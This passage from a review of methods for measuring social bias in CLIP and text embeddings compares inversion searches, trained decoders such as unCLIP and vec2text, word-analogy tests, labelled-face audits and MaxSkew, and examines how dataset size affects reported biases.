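The random draw would return 52% men if the gap were 0.001 instead of 0.01, and 95% if it were 0.03. The ideal maximiser would return 100% men in each case. Its output shows which gender matches better but not by how much, so a result of 98 men in 100 could come from a large gap or a trivial one.

In practice, the search can get stuck on an image that no small change would improve, even though a better one exists. The occasional images of women may arise this way, or they may be classifier errors. If they come from the search getting stuck, the count depends partly on how many starting points lead to each kind of image, which few people would call bias.

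Inversion also differs from association tests in that it depends on the best-matching images rather than the average, so the two methods can disagree even when both work correctly. Suppose photographs of male students have similarities to the prompt spread evenly from 0.20 to 0.32, and those of female students from 0.25 to 0.30. An association test would report a female association because the average is higher for women (0.275 against 0.26), but a search for the best match would return a man.

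The table gives only counts. It would be more informative to compare how well images for "a successful male student" and "a successful female student" match the neutral prompt, because the gap in cosine similarity would measure the size of any difference. This would take little extra work, since the controls already produce both sets of images.

### The classifier is also a CLIP model

The counts also depend on the model that labels the images. Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation*, tested how well CLIP recognises gender in 11,299 photographs. With full faces, ViT-B/16 correctly labelled 95.1% of the men and 93.1% of the women. With few visual cues, CLIP tends to choose "man". When the researchers cropped the photographs to show only the eyes, ViT-B/16 still got 97.7% of the men right but only 49.8%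 of the women. Low resolution wasn't the main reason for the drop, since CLIP did better on women's whole faces at a quarter of the resolution.

Inverted images are often distorted, which could lead the classifier to mislabel some women as men, but this is unlikely to explain the whole result. If half of the 100 student images had shown women, and the classifier had done as badly as on the cropped eyes, it would still have labelled about 26 images as women. It labelled only 2. The eye experiment tested three versions of CLIP that did not include ViT-B/32, which labelled the student images, but even the worst of the three would have labelled about 17 as women.

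Images with no clear gender are a bigger worry, because the classifier has to choose between two labels. In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people label 6,000 pictures from three image generators. The annotators could not determine a gender in 12.48% of them, for example because there was no visible face or no person. CLIP still gave every one of these pictures a gender label. Where the gender was clear, CLIP was right for 97.45% of the men and 90.15% of the women.

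When CLIP was the classifier, these errors made the generators' bias scores 4% to 9% too low. The study's best remedy was to remove pictures without a clear face before CLIP labelled the rest, which brought the scores within 1.3% of the human result. A version of CLIP designed to set aside doubtful pictures did much worse, labelling only 37% of the women correctly.

Researchers still use CLIP for this job. *GLEaN* (2026), a method for explaining the bias of image generators to the public, uses it instead of a dedicated face-analysis program because CLIP's broad training helps it handle different styles of image. This is a fair argument for generated images in general, but it is weaker for inverted images, which the program has optimised against a model closely related to the classifier. If OpenAI trained both models on the same data, as seems likely, both may associate the same pattern with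 "male", whether or not a person would see a man in it. The controls can't rule this out, because adding "male" to the prompt would also add such patterns.

People could check the inverted images by hand. Vandewiele and colleagues sorted 15,000 generated pictures this way and had to replace only 68, which showed either no person or both a man and a woman. They found no androgynous figures. Inverted images would be harder to sort, but there are only 1,000 from the neutral prompts, and an "unclear" option would show how many of the 98 men are recognisably men.

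### Images unlike any photograph

Even if people agreed with the labels, the images might not show how CLIP behaves with real photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, examined this problem for feature visualisation in networks that classify photographs. If a synthetic image of a cat shows which features a network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units as real cats do. They found that synthetic images largely take different paths through the network from photographs. They also rewired a network so that its visualisations showed whatever they chose, such as the *Mona Lisa*. When they scrambled the visualisations of the whole last layer, accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

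Nobody has tampered with CLIP in this way, and a match with a prompt differs from the response of a single unit. But a researcher could easily repeat the sanity check by running the student images produced by inversion and ordinary photographs of students through CLIP, then comparing their activations layer by layer.

One result from Kazemi and colleagues suggests that the check might fail. They searched a list of 11,913 words for the 20 whose embeddings were closest to that of the prompt "A beautiful landscape". These were words like "scenic" and "mountains". They then searched for the 20 words closest to the inverted image. Most were insults or obscenities, and none had anything to do with landscapes, even though the program had spent 3,400 steps making the image match the phrase.

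Kazemi and colleagues present this as part of their evidence of sexual and offensive material in CLIP's training data. They may be right, but there is a more mundane explanation. About 1,900 words on the list come from collections of obscenities, insults and names for body parts. Many are rare compounds that CLIP may never have learnt properly, so the embedding of a strange image could be close to theirs without any related meaning. For an ordinary photograph of the actress Dakota Johnson, the closest words included "eyes", "lips" and "actress", and the sexual words ranked lower.

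Inverting a text embedding may produce stranger images than inverting an image embedding. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) compares the two and reports more realistic results with image embeddings. This is probably because CLIP places texts and images in somewhat separate regions of its embedding space, so an image optimized to match a text as closely as possible may have an embedding unlike that of any photograph.

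An image can also match the prompt because it contains written words rather than a person. CLIP reads text in images so readily that, in OpenAI's tests, handwritten words often made it misclassify photographs. Fort and Whitaker had to steer their search away from the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to stop it from spelling out the prompt. They also found that some CLIP models were particularly bad at producing images, for no obvious reason, so images from two models may differ because one model is easier to invert. The gender table covers only one model and one set of search settings. A penalty on roughness might conceivably favour short hair over long, which could be tested by varying the penalties and repeating the count.

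These problems support the authors' warning that the biases may not appear in CLIP's ordinary use, which is comparing photographs that already exist. If men's photographs score 0.30 and women's 0.29, both will appear near the top of a search for students, and nobody will see the highest-scoring image that a program could construct.

### Associations that nobody listed

Inversion measures bias poorly, but it can reveal associations that no one thought to test for. Many of the images for "A successful female student in university" contained bras or partial nudity. An association test would have found this only if its list of attributes for students had included underwear. OpenAI made a similar point about neurons in 2021, saying that many biases are hard to anticipate and that tools like feature visualisation may help to find them early. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) reported a CLIP neuron whose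 visualisation had clearly sexual content, and took it as a glimpse of training data that outsiders could not inspect.

Kazemi and colleagues followed up by inverting the names of nine celebrities, 100 times each, and running the results through the filter that Stable Diffusion uses to block sexual images. With OpenAI's model, the filter flagged 94 images for Dakota Johnson and 88 for Jennifer Lopez, while the four male actors got between 7 and 22. (The counts changed considerably with other training data.)

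The results seem to show a strong association between women and sexual content, with some caveats. The filter also flagged the inversions of "A beautiful landscape" in three attempts, so a flagged image alone is not evidence about the person named. The comparison between women and men is more informative, but it covers only nine names and has exceptions. Jennifer Aniston got only 9, the same as Brad Pitt. Dakota Johnson is best known for the erotic *Fifty Shades* films, and "fifty" was among the words closest to her photograph, so some of her 94 may reflect her films rather than her gender.

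The text encoder provides some support that doesn't depend on synthetic images. The words closest to Johnson's name include many sexual ones, while those closest to Leonardo DiCaprio's include a few swear words but little that is sexual. Both names were compared with the same word list, so the list's surplus of obscenities can't explain the difference. An association test with many names of each gender, matched for the kind of work they are known for, would show whether the pattern holds in general. Inversion is probably best used to suggest hypotheses for tests like this.

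### Later searches

Researchers have continued to invert CLIP, but no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the gender test. Fort and Whitaker wanted to make better pictures. *Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning* (2025) reused the set-up of Kazemi and colleagues, including the dog and the kitten, to show that its method needs fewer steps.

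The closest later test of bias is by Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*. They also maximise a score and observe what happens to the people in the picture, but they adjust an image generator's random starting noise instead of the pixels. This limits the search to pictures the generator can make, which look much more like photographs. They examined several scores that developers use to improve generators, including CLIP's score for how well an image matches its prompt.

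The researchers began with pictures of women and men from four ethnic groups in 15 occupations. They then changed each picture over 100 steps to raise its score for a neutral prompt such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". When the score came from CLIP, more than 26% of the pictures of women turned into pictures of men, and 36.2% of the pictures of non-White people turned into pictures of White people. Pictures of White people overwhelmingly stayed as they were.

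Abdel Magid and colleagues also ran the search in reverse, to lower the score, which gave them a control that Kazemi and colleagues lacked. If any search tended to make people whiter, this one should have done so too, but non-White people kept their ethnicity more often. The score therefore seems to affect the result, beyond any effect of searching itself.

Their classifier is also somewhat better because it doesn't rely on how CLIP encodes the word "man". They averaged the CLIP embeddings of portraits of real people, grouped by self-reported race and gender, and assigned each generated picture to the group with the nearest average. The classifier still relies on CLIP's image encoder, so the score and the labels could share a bias.

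The 26% and the 98% measure different things. The 26% comes from a search that started from a picture of a woman and took 100 steps, and the 98% from one that started from noise and took 3,400. A longer search might have changed more of the women into men. Still, the two results agree in direction, which makes it less likely that the male default comes only from the distortions of pixel-by-pixel inversion.

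Abdel Magid and colleagues also found a parallel to the half-dressed students when they maximised PickScore for prompts about everyday activities, such as eating a pizza or riding a bike. PickScore comes from a CLIP-based model trained on people's choices between pictures. The share of pictures that a filter flagged as unsafe rose by 19 percentage points for women, compared with 7 for men. Because PickScore was also trained on people's preferences, CLIP may not be the source of the difference.

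## Decoding embeddings with a trained generator

Inverting CLIP by search tends to produce images unlike any photograph. A decoder trained to turn embeddings back into images or texts avoids this problem, because its output resembles the examples it learnt from. But those examples contain stereotypes, so a decoder may depict every nurse as a woman even if the embedding carries no information about gender.

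### What CLIP's image embedding keeps

In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) built a decoder for CLIP's image embeddings. OpenAI used their design, unCLIP, in its image generator DALL·E 2. Like Stable Diffusion, the decoder starts from random noise. Different noise gives a different picture, so one embedding can yield any number of pictures.

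The researchers used these variations to study what CLIP represents. They embedded a picture, decoded the embedding several times and compared the results. They reasoned that the embedding must contain the features that stay the same and lack those that vary. The variations of one surrealist painting, for example, kept its clock and style but changed less essential details.

This reasoning works for a clock, because few pictures contain one by chance, but it is less reliable for gender. If nearly all the nurses in its training data were women, the decoder might draw every nurse as a woman, and gender would seem to be in the embedding even if it wasn't.

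One experiment used a photograph of an apple bearing a label with the word "iPod". Choosing between three descriptions, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and "Granny Smith" 0.02%, but the decoder usually produced apples from the same embedding and never an iPod. The two results are compatible because CLIP's percentages magnify small differences in cosine similarity. With CLIP's usual scale factor of about 100, a gap of 0.085 produces those percentages. A labelled benchmark and a decoder can therefore give different results for the same embedding without either being faulty. If CLIP labels a photograph of a female doctor "nurse", the embedding may still contain the information needed to generate a doctor.

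Ramesh and colleagues also decoded simplified embeddings. They kept only the 20 combinations of numbers that vary most between images, then 30, and so on up to 320. A picture decoded from 20 combinations might show food and perhaps a container, while one decoded from more showed tomatoes and a bottle. The same method could show how many combinations are needed before a person's apparent gender or skin colour appears, which would indicate how prominent these features are in CLIP's embeddings, but the researchers didn't test this.

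The decoder often mixed up the colours or relative sizes of two objects. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the embedding may not record which colour belongs to which object. The big kitten that Kazemi and colleagues got by searching fits this explanation. Complex scenes also lacked detail, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to the decoder, since it first makes a picture only 64 pixels wide. Both explanations are plausible guesses, and it would be similarly unclear whether a stereotype in the output came from the embedding or the decoder.

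A photograph of a nurse usually shows a man or a woman, so its embedding will normally contain information about gender. Testing for a stereotype requires an embedding that leaves gender open, such as that of the words "a nurse". But the decoder was trained on image embeddings and works less well with text embeddings. The researchers used a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, where lower is better. Feeding text embeddings directly to the decoder gave a score of 16.55. First using another network, called the prior, to turn the caption into a suitable image embedding improved the score to 7.99.

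The prior may add its own bias. In the version that worked best, it generated two image embeddings for each caption and kept the one that matched the caption better. Suppose that 70% of its embeddings for "a nurse" represent women, and that these always match the caption slightly better than those representing men. Keeping the better of two would raise the share of women to 91%, because a man would appear only if both candidates were men. Searching for the best match exaggerates bias in the same way, but more strongly.

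### Recovering text from its embedding

Most research on decoding text embeddings is about privacy. Companies often store embeddings of documents in databases run by other firms, on the assumption that nobody can read them. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that this assumption is wrong. Their method, vec2text, works by repeated correction:

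1. A language model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings guesses the text behind the target embedding.
2. The original embedding model embeds the guess.
3. A second language model receives the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings. It writes a corrected text.
4. The program embeds the new text and repeats the correction, up to 50 times.

In one example, the text was a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first guess had the right name but called him "an artist", born in Erlangen on 11 August 1974. The second had the right profession and year but the wrong day and town. The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth matched the text exactly. Over these four rounds, the cosine similarity to the target rose from 0.85 to 1.00.

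For passages of 32 tokens (words or word fragments), the first guess was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction, with several candidate texts kept at each round, recovered 92% of the passages exactly. This accuracy depends on comparing embeddings. In a simpler version that followed only one candidate, 52% of the texts were exactly right after 50 rounds, but that fell to 4.2% when the correcting model wasn't given the embedding of its latest guess.

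Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the main experiment and got 94%. With an OpenAI embedding model, they recovered only 4.8% of the 32-token passages, compared with 60.9% in the original study. The decoder for short passages was not publicly available, so they used one made for texts of up to 128 tokens. They conclude that vec2text is sensitive to length, but that may not fully explain the result, because the same decoder did very well on Quora questions, which average about 16 tokens. The 32-token passages were longer texts cut off at that point, and perhaps the decoder handles complete sentences better. A poor reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the embedding lacks the information, because the decoder may be the cause.

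Newer commercial models are also vulnerable to the attack. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. With at most five corrections, vec2text recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. For Mistral's embedding model, the figures were 31.6% and 18.5%.

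Many health questions follow a formula, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease, and a decoder that has learnt the formula needs less information from the embedding. The results therefore don't show that the embeddings preserve medical information especially well. Elaasar and Lopes point out that they did not test the decoder with no embedding, or with the embedding of a different text, so they can't separate the decoder's contribution from the embedding's.

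Vec2text needs a new decoder for every embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduces ZSinvert, a method that avoids this. An ordinary language model proposes next words, and the program keeps the partial sentences whose embeddings are closest to the target. Another model then rewrites the results into a more likely text. The method usually recovers the gist rather than the wording. For example, it reconstructed a sentence about the cost of removing a 45-foot tree in different words, but with the same height and price.

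### A perfect decoder would reveal no stereotype

Suppose a researcher embeds "The nurse finished the shift" and a decoder returns the same sentence. The embedding may be much closer to "woman" than to "man", but the output doesn't show this because the original sentence didn't mention gender. A picture of the nurse, however, would normally have to show someone who looks like a man or a woman. A stereotype can appear only where the output has to specify something the embedding leaves open.

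Text reconstruction is an awkward measure of bias because the score would depend heavily on the quality of the decoder, which has nothing to do with the bias of the embedding model. If a decoder recovers 94% of neutral sentences exactly, stereotypes can appear only in the other 6%. A less accurate decoder could reveal more stereotypes in the same embeddings because it would make more mistakes.

Accurate reconstruction shows that information about a person survives in an embedding. When Morris and colleagues tested vec2text on clinical notes containing invented names, it recovered 94% of the first names. The embedding of a CV could likewise preserve the applicant's name, which can indicate gender or ethnicity. That makes discrimination possible, but doesn't show that a recruitment system using the embedding would discriminate.

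### An early warning from word analogies

Research on word embeddings ran into a similar problem years earlier. Simple arithmetic on these embeddings can solve analogies. To complete "man is to king as woman is to x", a program takes the vector for "king", subtracts "man", adds "woman" and looks for the closest word, which is "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used the same method on embeddings trained on Google News to find the analogy in the title of their paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* The program was in effect a very simple decoder, which turned a new vector into the nearest suitable word.

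The choice of suitable words turned out to matter a great deal. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the standard software never returns a word from the question. When asked "man is to doctor as woman is to x", it could not answer "doctor", however close that word was. They removed the restriction and tried again:

| Question | Answer with the restriction | Answer without it |
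|---|---|---|
| Man is to doctor as woman is to x | gynecologist | doctor |
| He is to doctor as she is to x | nurse | doctor |
| Man is to computer programmer as woman is to x | homemaker | computer programmer |

The unrestricted version isn't a fair test either, so its results don't show that the embeddings were unbiased. On a standard set of analogies, removing the restriction reduced accuracy from 74% to 21%, mostly because the program returned a word from the question. For example, it answered that man is to king as woman is to king. Replacing "man" with "woman" often moves the vector so little that the original word remains the closest. The unrestricted program therefore hides a stereotype in the same way as an accurate text decoder, by returning its input. The restriction forces the program to return a different word, which may be much farther from the vector.

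Bolukbasi and colleagues also used a more systematic method that searched for pairs of words that differ in the same way as "she" and "he". It produced 150 pairs, which ten crowd workers rated. At least five of the ten judged 29 pairs to be stereotypes, such as "sewing" and "carpentry", and 72 to be appropriate, such as "queen" and "king". These counts give a better sense of proportion than one striking example, but the results still depend on the settings. When Nissim and colleagues used this method to find the female counterpart of "doctor", the original settings gave "midwife". Searching only the 10,000 most common words gave "nurse", and searching 100,000 gave "gynecologist". A stricter limit on how far apart the two words could be gave "doctors".

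Researchers' expectations can also affect the results. In the first version of a 2019 paper, Thomas Manzini and colleagues reported that the embeddings completed "black is to criminal as caucasian is to x" with "police". According to Nissim and colleagues, Manzini's team had accidentally reversed the query, so the analogy actually linked "caucasian" with "criminal" and "black" with "police". The team had chosen it from a list of the program's top answers, and a long enough list will often contain something that looks like a stereotype.

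None of this means that word embeddings are unbiased, as Nissim and colleagues stress. Bolukbasi and colleagues had better evidence of bias in the same paper. They measured where each occupation lay between "he" and "she", and these positions had a Spearman correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female the occupations were. The positions also had a correlation of 0.81 with those in a second set of embeddings, made from different text with a different algorithm. These measurements use every occupation and don't depend on which words a program is allowed to return.

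### Is the bias in the embedding or the decoder?

A skewed set of decoded pictures has at least two possible explanations, and Bayes' rule shows why they are hard to tell apart. Let e be the embedding, and consider only pictures of nurses. An ideal decoder would draw women and men in the ratio

P(woman | e) / P(man | e) = [P(e | woman) / P(e | man)] × [P(woman) / P(man)]

The first factor on the right is the evidence about gender in the embedding. The second is the ratio of women to men among the nurses in the decoder's training data. If the embedding contains no evidence about gender but 80% of those nurses are women, the product is 1 × 4, and 80% of the pictures will show women. If the training data are balanced but the embedding favours women by 4 to 1, the product is 4 × 1, again giving 80%. If both favour women by 4 to 1, the product is 16, which gives 94%.

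Training a decoder on balanced data would distinguish the first two cases, because the share of women would fall to 50% in one and stay at 80% in the other. The data has to be balanced within each occupation, since a collection with equal numbers of women and men overall could still contain only female nurses and male mechanics.

A less demanding option is to compare two decoders trained on different data. If their results differ, at least one decoder is contributing to the skew. Agreement is harder to interpret because internet image datasets tend to contain the same stereotypes, so both decoders could be adding the same skew.

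Researchers can also remove the information in the embedding and observe what the decoder does without it. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) applied this idea to speech translation systems that have to choose between masculine and feminine forms in the target language. Without any information from the audio, one type of decoder still favored masculine forms, with a preference of 0.74 to 0.81 depending on the language. Masculine forms made up only 0.68 to 0.71 of the training data, so the data does not fully explain the decoder's bias.

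The unCLIP decoder allows a similar test. During training, Ramesh and colleagues replaced the embedding with zeros or a placeholder 10% of the time, so the decoder can work without one. It also accepts a written caption, so a researcher could give it the caption "a nurse" with zeros for the embedding, and then the same caption with CLIP's embedding of those words. The first set of pictures would show how the decoder tends to depict nurses on its own, and the difference between the sets would show what the embedding adds. Ramesh and colleagues generated pictures both ways, but only to compare their quality.

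Another check is to embed the output again. If pictures of male and female nurses match the target embedding equally well, the decoder probably supplied the gender. The same check exposes invented text. In ZSinvert, the model that rewrites the results never sees the target embedding. For one embedding model, Zhang and colleagues found that rewriting raised the overlap with the original words from 32% to 54%, but lowered the cosine similarity to the target from 0.94 to 0.87. The rewriting model was supplying likely words from its own training. These were often correct, but a model that does this could also supply stereotypes.

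However, comparing how well pictures of male and female nurses match an embedding is very similar to an association test. If researchers need that comparison to interpret the decoded pictures, the decoded ones add little to the measurement, though they may still suggest new associations to test.

Researchers can also keep the decoder fixed and edit the embedding, so that any change in the pictures must come from the edit. *Negation without Confusion* (2026) treats the part of the "dentist" embedding that points in the direction of "man" as gender bias, and replaces it with a part that points towards "woman". But "dentist" and "man" both refer to people, so the part that the method removes isn't purely about gender. Using the difference between "man" and "woman" as the direction would largely avoid this problem.

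### Text inversion is almost unused as a test of bias

No published study appears to have used text inversion to measure social bias. Work on bias in text embeddings, such as Rakivnenko and colleagues' comparison of nine models, generally relies on association scores. Researchers have used decoders to interpret embeddings for other purposes. *Vec2Sent* (2020) trains a decoder to examine what sentence embeddings contain, and suggests using it to complete analogies with whole sentences. *Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models* (2023) describes a language model that can explain embeddings in words. *Interpreting Conversational Dense Retrieval by Rewriting-Enhanced Inversion of Session Embedding* (2024) uses vec2text to convert the embeddings in a conversational search system into readable text.

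Some newer embeddings may be better suited to a bias test because they represent a likely answer instead of the original text. With *LLM2Vec-Gen* (2026), the embedding of a question about polar bears decodes to words such as "Arctic", "ice" and "snow". A question about an unnamed nurse could decode to an answer containing "she" or "he", which could reveal a gender stereotype.

With ordinary text embeddings, a researcher could decode pairs of sentences such as "The nurse finished his shift" and "The nurse finished her shift", and count how often the decoder mistakenly changes "his" to "her" and the reverse. Adding a little random noise to the embeddings would produce more mistakes to count. If "his" became "her" more often than the reverse for nurses but not for mechanics, the embedding, the decoder or both would contain a stereotype. Repeating the test with a decoder trained on balanced text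 would help to show which.

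## Labelled-face benchmarks, and whether the methods agree on the effect of more training data

A labelled benchmark uses photographs of real people, so it avoids the distortions of inverted and decoded images. It also tests CLIP on sorting pictures, a task people use it for. CLIP assigns each photograph the label whose embedding is closest to the photograph's, even if none of the labels fits. The labels are written text, so anyone can make up a new set in seconds.

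### An audit with offensive labels

Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), most of them at OpenAI, carried out the first audit in *Evaluating CLIP*. They had CLIP classify 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of cropped faces with roughly equal numbers from seven racial groups, using 21 labels. Fourteen labels combined a race with a gender, so every face had a correct label. The other seven were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

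CLIP gave 4.9% of the faces a non-human label, and it gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (Berg, Hall and colleagues, 2022), a paper on reducing CLIP's bias, later repeated the test. The table shows the percentage of faces in each group that got an offensive label.

| Labels | Study | Black | White | Indian | Latino | Middle Eastern | Southeast Asian | East Asian |
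|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime-related | Agarwal and colleagues | 16.4 | 24.9 | 24.4 | 10.8 | 19.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Crime-related | Berg and colleagues | 3.0 | 26.9 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 8.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Non-human | Agarwal and colleagues | 14.4 | 5.5 | 7.6 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Non-human | Berg and colleagues | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

In the original audit, Black faces were by far the most likely to get a non-human label. White faces got crime-related labels most often, contrary to what stereotypes would suggest. Competition between labels may explain this, because the model assigns a crime label only if it matches the face better than the correct label does. Captions on the internet seldom mention that somebody is white, so "white man" may be a weak match even for a white man's face.

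The rerun produced almost no non-human labels, and the share of Black faces with a crime-related label was 3.0% instead of 16.4%. Berg and colleagues used a smaller version of CLIP, ViT-B/16 instead of ViT-L/14. They also began each label with "a photo of a", and it's unclear from the original paper whether the audit did too. The smaller model, the wording or both apparently removed the audit's most disturbing result. *DataComp* (2023), a project that compares ways of selecting training data, also found non-human labels on at most 0.1% of the faces in any group, although its models had learnt from images with blurred faces.

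Agarwal and colleagues showed how much the results depend on the choice of labels. People under 20 got offensive labels more often than older people, so the researchers added the label "child" and ran the test again. The share of people aged 10 to 19 who got a crime-related or non-human label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%, while the share among people over 70 fell only from 10.4% to 9.4%.

CLIP itself was the same in both runs. Suppose a boy's face has a similarity of 0.24 to "criminal" and 0.23 to the correct label for his race and gender. CLIP classifies him as a criminal. If the list also includes "child", with a similarity of 0.25, CLIP classifies him as a child, but his face is still closer to "criminal" than to the label for his race and gender. The error rate therefore depends on the list of labels as well as on CLIP. It is useful to a company that will use the same list, but much less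 useful as a measure of the bias in the embeddings.

Counting only the most probable label also hides associations with less probable ones. When Agarwal and colleagues tested photographs of members of Congress against 300 occupation labels, the most probable labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". When they counted every label with a probability of at least 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

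### MaxSkew and the recall gap

Error rates suit labels that are wrong for everyone. In an image search, what matters is who appears near the top of the results, and MaxSkew measures this. A researcher searches a set of faces for a description such as "a photo of a smart person", takes the top k results and computes, for each group,

skew = ln(the group's share of the top k / its target share)

MaxSkew is the largest of these values. If the top 1,000 results contain 600 men and 400 women, and the target is an even split, the skew is ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 for men and ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22 for women. MaxSkew is therefore 0.18. Berg and colleagues averaged MaxSkew over many descriptions and got 0.185 for one version of CLIP, equivalent to roughly a 60 to 40 split, and 0.233 for another, equivalent to roughly 63 to 37.

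Berg and colleagues' MaxSkew scores for race (0.549) and gender (0.233) in the same model aren't really comparable, because the metric's range depends on the number of groups. With an even target, MaxSkew can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, for two gender groups, but it can reach 1.95 for seven racial groups. The paper nevertheless describes the racial bias as more than twice as large.

They prefer MaxSkew to the association test, whose effect size changed sign when they slightly reworded the descriptions. It also had opposite signs on FairFace and UTKFace, another collection of faces. This is a serious problem for the association test, but the comparison is unfair because MaxSkew is never negative and so can't show a reversal. If a search switches from 60% men to 60% women, MaxSkew stays at 0.18. MaxSkew is also not very stable across sets of photographs. The model that scored 0.233 on FairFace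 scored 0.034 on UTKFace, which corresponds to a split of about 52% to 48%.

The recall gap measures how much better CLIP works for one group than for another. Each photograph has one right caption in a large pool, and recall@5 is the share of photographs for which that caption is among CLIP's five best matches. If recall@5 is 80% for photographs of men and 72% for photographs of women, the gap is 8 percentage points. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) uses this gap and a related measure that can handle more than two groups. A gap can also have causes outside the model. For example, if the captions for photographs of women are vaguer, the right one will be harder to find however good the model is.

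### Whose labels, and which photographs?

Most benchmarks record how a person looks to somebody else. Crowd workers judged the race, gender and age of the people in FairFace from their pictures. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), two people did the same for 648 images. Their agreement on race, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.654, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They often disagreed about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern. Random labelling mistakes mix the groups together, which tends to make a real difference between them look smaller.

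FairFace also contains only photographs of faces. This makes scoring easy, because a face can't show whether somebody is a thief, so a crime-related label is always wrong. But the photographs that people sort or search for usually include clothes, objects and a setting, any of which could strengthen or weaken a stereotype. Ramos and colleagues found that even choosing different subsets of a single dataset can change which model looks more biased.

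### Two sizes of LAION

LAION-400M and LAION-2B are public collections of about 400 million and 2.3 billion image-caption pairs from the web. The OpenCLIP project has released models of the same design trained on each, so researchers can ask whether the larger collection leads to more bias.

The two collections differ in filtering as well as size. Their makers kept only image-text pairs with a minimum cosine similarity under OpenAI's CLIP, which was 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for the later collection that includes LAION-2B. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, also warn that the batch size and the number of passes through the data probably affected their results. A difference between two models may therefore have causes other than the amount of data.

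### Fewer sexual images with the larger dataset

Kazemi and colleagues repeated their celebrity inversions with two OpenCLIP models of the same size as the OpenAI model they had used (ViT-B/16). The table shows how many images, out of 100 for each name, Stable Diffusion's filter flagged as sexual.

| Name | OpenAI's data, 400 million pairs | LAION-400M | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jennifer Aniston | 9 | 50 | 6 |
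| Dakota Johnson | 94 | 53 | 43 |
| Demi Lovato | 80 | 29 | 11 |
| Zendaya | 60 | 20 | 7 |
| Jennifer Lopez | 88 | 32 | 19 |
| Johnny Depp | 18 | 18 | 14 |
| Leonardo DiCaprio | 22 | 4 | 1 |
| Brad Pitt | 9 | 19 | 25 |
| George Clooney | 7 | 3 | 2 |

From LAION-400M to LAION-2B, the count fell for eight of the nine names and rose only for Brad Pitt. Many of the changes are small enough to be chance, but the falls for Aniston, Lovato, Zendaya and Lopez are hard to explain that way. The average count fell from 37 to 17 for the five women and stayed at about 11 for the four men, so the difference between women and men shrank along with the total.

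The source of the data seems to matter at least as much as the amount. OpenAI's dataset is about as large as LAION-400M, but the women's average with OpenAI's model was 66, compared with 37. Kazemi and colleagues link the higher counts for LAION-400M to explicit pictures earlier researchers found in it. This is plausible, but they didn't compare how much explicit material the two LAION datasets contain.

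Each dataset also has only one model. Running 100 searches averages out the random noise at the start of each search, but not the randomness in training the model. Two models trained on identical data might give different counts, particularly since some CLIP models are much easier to invert than others.

### More "criminal" labels in large models, fewer in small ones

Birhane and colleagues adapted OpenAI's audit to compare models trained on the two LAION datasets. They used 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database. The people in the portraits have neutral expressions, wear identical grey T-shirts, and chose their own race and gender from a list. Birhane and colleagues kept the audit's seven offensive labels but replaced its 14 labels for race and gender with a single label, "human being".

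The result depended on the size of the model. With ViT-L/14, which has 428 million parameters, the probability of "criminal" was 65% higher for Black men and 69% higher for Latino men with LAION-2B than with LAION-400M. With the ViT-B models, which have about 150 million, it was 20% lower for Black men and 47% lower for Latino men. (The paper is ambiguous about whether these are relative changes or percentage points.)

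The rise has received more attention than the fall. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an earlier audit with the same portraits and labels, found that the average "criminal" score for Black men rose from 0.22 to 0.65 with the larger dataset. *New research scaling generative AI datasets disproportionately scales racist outputs* (2024), the Mozilla Foundation's press release for the later study, opens by stating that larger datasets make the label more likely for people of colour, without mentioning the exception for smaller models. Girrbach and colleagues also omit the exception.

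Several of the 14 models are also snapshots from the same training run, so the sample is smaller than it seems. For ViT-L/14, the comparison is between two snapshots from one LAION-400M run and one model trained on LAION-2B. The results could therefore reflect peculiarities of those two training runs instead of a general effect of scale.

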